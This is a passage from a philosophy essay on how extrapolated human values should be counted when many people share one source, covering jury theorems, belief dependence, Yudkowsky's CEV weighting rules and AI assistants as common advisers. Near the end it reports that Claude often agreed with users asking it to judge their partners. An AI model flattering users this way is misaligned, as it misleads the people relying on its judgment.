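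We can easily find features that fit cases whose answers we already know. The temperance movement is a fairer test, because the Chinese reformers modelled their pledge on its pledge to give up alcohol. Brewers could argue against the movement, wives described what drunken husbands did to them, and people who broke the pledge could leave. Temperance has nearly all the features, yet it led to Prohibition, which most Americans came to see as a mistake. The value may have been sound even if the law was not. Either way, Americans in 1910 couldn't have used the features to decide how far to go.

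Victims' own protests are of limited help in judging whether it is wrong to eat lamb. Sheep can't campaign for themselves, and if victims had to lead every moral reform, nobody could improve the treatment of animals or infants. Animals do struggle and flee, which is some evidence about what they mind, but people still have to speak for them, and those people may be wrong.

### Judging by absorbed values

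All these verdicts come from people who learned at school that slavery was evil and the Nazis were monsters. If Germany had won the war, its schoolchildren might now fill in the table with the columns reversed. If we approve of abolition because our teachers did, citing it to defend social influence looks like selective debunking in reverse.

One reply is that people at the time had the standards they needed. Crooked Timber's *Anti-presentism = anti-wokeism?* (2023) claims that slavery was never generally accepted in modern times, and points out that even John Locke, whom it calls an enslaver, used antislavery rhetoric against absolute monarchy. This seems too strong as a claim about free Christians in 1720, but it is much more plausible if slaves are counted too. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue around 1789, nearly nine people in ten were slaves, so saying that people there accepted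 slavery leaves out most of the population. But supporters and opponents of slavery disagreed partly about whether to count everyone equally.

The case against sorting by origin holds even if the columns are reversed, because the bottom row still contains opinions of both kinds. A committed Nazi would have to admit that social influence spread both his own creed and the democratic opinions he despised. Only someone who approved of everything in that row, or of nothing in it, could avoid the conclusion.

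The finer features depend more on our values, since a Nazi would deny that Jewish testimony mattered. But we can justify wanting that testimony without assuming that the Nazi's values are wrong. An extrapolation is supposed to supply missing facts, and people who have never heard from those their values harm are missing facts that might change their minds by their own standards.

Even so, knowing the facts may not change a person's moral view unless other people object too. John Newton captained slave ships, so he had seen more of the trade than almost any abolitionist. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade, and he looked back on it in horror only later in life, when others had begun to challenge it seriously.

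## How should a value count when many people took it from one source?

Newton's change of heart suggests that the number of people who object to a practice matters, but those people may all be repeating one person. Suppose the speaker who persuaded Clara becomes a preacher, tours for ten years, and convinces a million people that eating animals is wrong. If we extrapolate from everybody's values, we have to decide whether to count that view a million times or once.

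The answer depends on what the count is for. A head count can supply evidence, as on a jury, where the defendant's guilt doesn't depend on what the jurors want. It can also give each person a fair say, as when a family votes on where to go on holiday. People who all took a value from one preacher may add very little as evidence and still be entitled to a full say.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

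Condorcet published the basic result, his jury theorem, in 1785. It assumes that jurors are all equally likely to be right, that each is right more than half the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three jurors and about 98% of the time with 101. If jurors are right less than half the time, larger juries do worse. When each juror is right 40% of the time, the majority of a 101-person jury is right about 2% of the time.

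If 100 of the 101 jurors simply copy the foreman, the majority is right 60% of the time, exactly as often as he is.

Two people judge independently if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Independent judges can still agree often. Barnett (2019) points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time, just because both are good judges. If they judge independently, their agreement raises the probability that they are right from 83% to 96%, but if one copies the other, it stays at 83%.

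Most groups lie somewhere in between. A formula from statistics gives the effective number of judges in a group of *n* people as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between their judgments, leaving aside the agreement that comes from their being right. The formula compares how steady different averages are. The average of *n* independent judgments has 1/*n* of the variance (a measure of scatter) of a single judgment. If every pair correlates at *r*, the fraction is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* instead. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally steady.

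With 1,000 people and *r* = 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. With a million people it is still about 10, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*. A correlation of 0.1 is also easy to overlook, because two people who each say yes half the time would agree on 55% of questions instead of 50%.

The formula is also easy to misuse. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 people copy the preacher exactly and the other 500 think for themselves. The average correlation is about 0.25, which gives an effective number of 4, yet the group contains 501 separate judgments. The 4 measures how informative a plain head count is when half the people counted repeat one man's judgment. If we know who copied whom, we can do much better by counting the preacher's judgment once and each of the 500 independent judgments once.

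### Followers who would have noticed a mistake

Few people copy so blindly. In "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013), Jennifer Lackey argued that beliefs taken from someone else can still add support. Barnett explains that she distinguishes followers who use their own judgment in relying on a source from those who merely repeat it. A follower who uses judgment might check the preacher's argument, or at least whether the preacher was reliable, and would have stopped following if something had looked wrong.

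Whether followers check a view independently can make a large difference. Suppose the preacher is right five times in six, and a follower who checks his view has a 50% chance of catching a mistake and never rejects a correct view. Her agreement then raises the probability that he is right from 83% to 91%. If ten followers check independently and all agree, the odds that he is right rise to 5,120 to one. If all ten check in the same way, and so miss the same mistakes, the probability stays at 91%.

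Lackey accepts that parrots add nothing, but she says this is because they are irrational and so not the equals of the person they copy. Barnett thinks the explanation still has to include dependence. In his main example, Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from how it moves its head, and millions of other people can tell from how it struts. Both methods are 90% reliable, everyone has good evidence for their own method, and nobody ever misapplies it. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think the two equally likely, even though nobody is irrational and the millions may never have met.

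On his account, a further opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the earlier one could have predicted it with certainty. This seems right, and it is a problem for a discount aimed at social influence. A thousand people who reason alone, but from the same assumption and by the same steps, are in the same position as the people watching the strut. An extrapolation that counted them as a thousand judges and the preacher's followers as one would penalize the followers only because their agreement came from social contact.

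Barnett also considers a charismatic persuader. If we expected her to win people over however bad her argument was, their agreement would add little support to her view. For the preacher, we need to know how often he persuades listeners when he is right and how often when he is wrong. Suppose the figures are 80% and 60%, and the listeners decide independently. Each convert then favours his view by four to three, but each unconvinced listener counts against it by two to one. If he persuades eight listeners out of ten, the evidence favours his view by about five to two. If he persuades six, it is nearly three to one against. A million followers could therefore be evidence against the preacher's view if enough other listeners were unconvinced.

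Another defence of followers is that they may be good at choosing whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe David Coady's example of people who can't forecast the weather but can recognize a good forecaster. Their reliance on a forecaster is some evidence that he is reliable. But the useful information is their assessment of him, as Barnett says of a similar case. Once we know that a follower vetted the preacher and approved, learning that she also gave up lamb gives us no further evidence about lamb. She can also check his claims about farms far more easily than his moral judgment, for the same reasons that any single moral adviser is hard to assess.

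If two people have different weaknesses and so rarely make the same mistake, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between independent judges. For example, a sheep farmer and one of the preacher's followers probably err in opposite directions about animals. If both think a way of transporting lambs is cruel, that is better evidence than two followers thinking so.

All this assumes that there are facts about value for the crowd to be right about. A constructivist hardly needs to count how many people hold a value, because extrapolating the followers' values already shows what they would value on reflection. A realist has more use for the count, but should still worry that a million people who heard the same sermons when young will share some mistakes even after long reflection.

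### A fair say

The followers may have copied their judgments from the preacher, but each of them can still be harmed separately. If the preacher also taught them to sing together on Sundays, and the extrapolation led to a world with no room for it, a million people would lose something they love.

Discounting people's values because they came from a common source would treat those people as less than full participants, whose wishes count fully only if they are original. Ordinary voting gives a woman who follows her union's recommendation one vote, the same as her neighbour who read every manifesto.

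Suppose a town of 1,000 people has to decide whether shops should open on Sundays. Nine hundred belong to one church and want the shops closed, and their judgments correlate at 0.5 because they listened to the same minister. The other hundred want the shops open, and their judgments are fully independent. Weighting each side by its effective number of independent judgments gives the church members about 2 votes against 100, so a tenth of the town would outvote the rest.

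A discount for values taken from one source would fall hardest on religions and other close communities, which often pass on their values from a single book or teacher and say so openly. Other people absorb values from schools, films and newspapers that millions share, but nobody can easily trace which value came from which source. A discount that relied on known sources would therefore partly penalize people whose source is well known.

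Thomas Kelly, whom Alves and Posselt quote, says that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. He is right that the additional Muslims would add no evidence for Islam, but each of them would have the same claim to a say as anybody else.

When a million people take a value from one preacher, counting them all equally gives him far more influence than someone without an audience. This inequality is real, and it is the best objection to equal counting. But taking away the followers' say would penalize them for his advantage. It is fairer to extrapolate each follower's values before counting them, supplying the facts and the other side's arguments. Followers who would then drop the value no longer add to his influence, and those who would keep it are no longer just passing on his opinion.

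### How the 2004 proposal adds people up

CEV broadly works in this order, and it weighs how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong, clear preference of 10%. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future.

According to Arbital, each living person starts with equal weight, including small children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. Arbital also predicts that even a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals could decide the matter, because most people would gain little from hurting them once a superintelligence was at work. The preacher's followers might therefore get their way even if they were far from a majority.

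These rules ignore where people got their views, so a million people add the same amount of agreement whether they each reached a view separately or all took it from the preacher. The rules may even favour the preacher's views, because a wish counts for more if people support it with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", and a good preacher gives his followers both. Extrapolation would weaken this advantage only where it removed those feelings or doctrines.

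Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rules while writing the essay. He decided that they belonged mainly to a world people might later choose to live in, and that the starting procedure should include them only if they didn't make it too hard to change. But he strongly disliked a related idea, that people's wishes should count in proportion to their wisdom and kindness, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". The same objection applies to weighting people by how independently they think. His proposal is meant to determine what humankind wants, and someone can want a thing just as much when a million others want it for the same reason.

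### Converting people before the count

Equal counting gives anyone who knows an extrapolation is coming and cares about the result a reason to convert as many others as possible before it starts. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial design, and he discusses what to say to programmers with hostile aims. He doesn't discuss missionaries, who could change the result without changing the design by converting the people whose values will be extrapolated.

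A reader's comment below Arbital's page makes this worry more serious. The reader argues that if CEV is meant to prevent conflict, everyone needs enough influence to have no reason to defect, and that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. Some of these people could also pay for a great many conversions.

The incentive is weaker than it looks, because only conversions that survive the extrapolation count. If 5% of the preacher's million would keep the value after full information and long reflection, he has gained 50,000 lasting supporters. He could gain more by finding arguments that hold up or, unfortunately, by indoctrinating people so thoroughly that nothing could change their minds.

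A discount for common sources would remove most of the reward for open mass conversion, but it would give people a reason to hide the source. Suppose the values of the preacher's million followers correlate at 0.5, so their effective number is 2. If he splits them into a hundred groups of 10,000, with different names and founders and no visible connection, each group has an effective number of 2 and the total is 200. He has multiplied his influence by a hundred without persuading anyone new, while a church that openly names its founder gets the full discount.

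An AI system that could read people's minds in detail, as Yudkowsky imagines, would be harder to fool. But a convert may remember only a persuasive neighbour and a leaflet, and not know who paid for the leaflet, so the system would also have to trace money and messages between people.

Using people's values from some past date would stop a late rush of conversions, but it would also ignore everything they had honestly learned since. The date would have to be early, because people have been able to read about CEV since 2004.

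### One adviser for everybody

An AI assistant can be a common source for more people than any preacher could reach. In the bridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 70% of participants thought it right to push the stranger after ChatGPT argued for it, and 27% did after it argued against it. Suppose a million people ask one assistant that question, and it gives them all the same answer, which could as easily have been the opposite. The shared advice moves each person's chance of saying yes 21.5 points above or below its average. If their judgments are otherwise independent, the correlation between them is 0.215² divided by the variance of a single answer, 0.25, or about 0.19. The million judgments then count for about as much as five independent ones.

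If the assistant gives different people different answers, as ChatGPT did when researchers reworded a similar question, much of this correlation disappears. An inconsistent assistant is a bad adviser to each person, but its inconsistency keeps them from all erring in the same direction.

Using several assistants may not help much if they resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to many language models and found that their answers were very similar. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, models from different companies mostly compared it to a river or a weaver.

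People's own writing can converge too. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about cultural topics, with or without suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mainly by drawing the Indian participants towards American styles. This is fairly direct evidence of convergence in what people write, but it may not extend to what they value, since someone can accept a suggested sentence about a festival and still celebrate the festival the way her family always has.

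There is less evidence about values. Rahman and colleagues found a shift towards personal values with all three models they tested, so switching between these models would not have cancelled it. But a shared shift doesn't necessarily make people more alike, because if everyone moves five points the same way, they remain as far apart as before. Assistants could even drive opinions apart by agreeing with each user, as Claude often did when people asked it to judge their partners. Shared AI systems can make people's wording and their answers to a single question more alike, but no experiment has yet shown them doing this to lasting commitments.

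If it does happen, it won't only affect people who follow somebody. Dev might work out an argument alone and then ask an assistant to check it for mistakes, and a million other careful people might do the same. Any mistake the assistant tends to miss would then survive in all their arguments.
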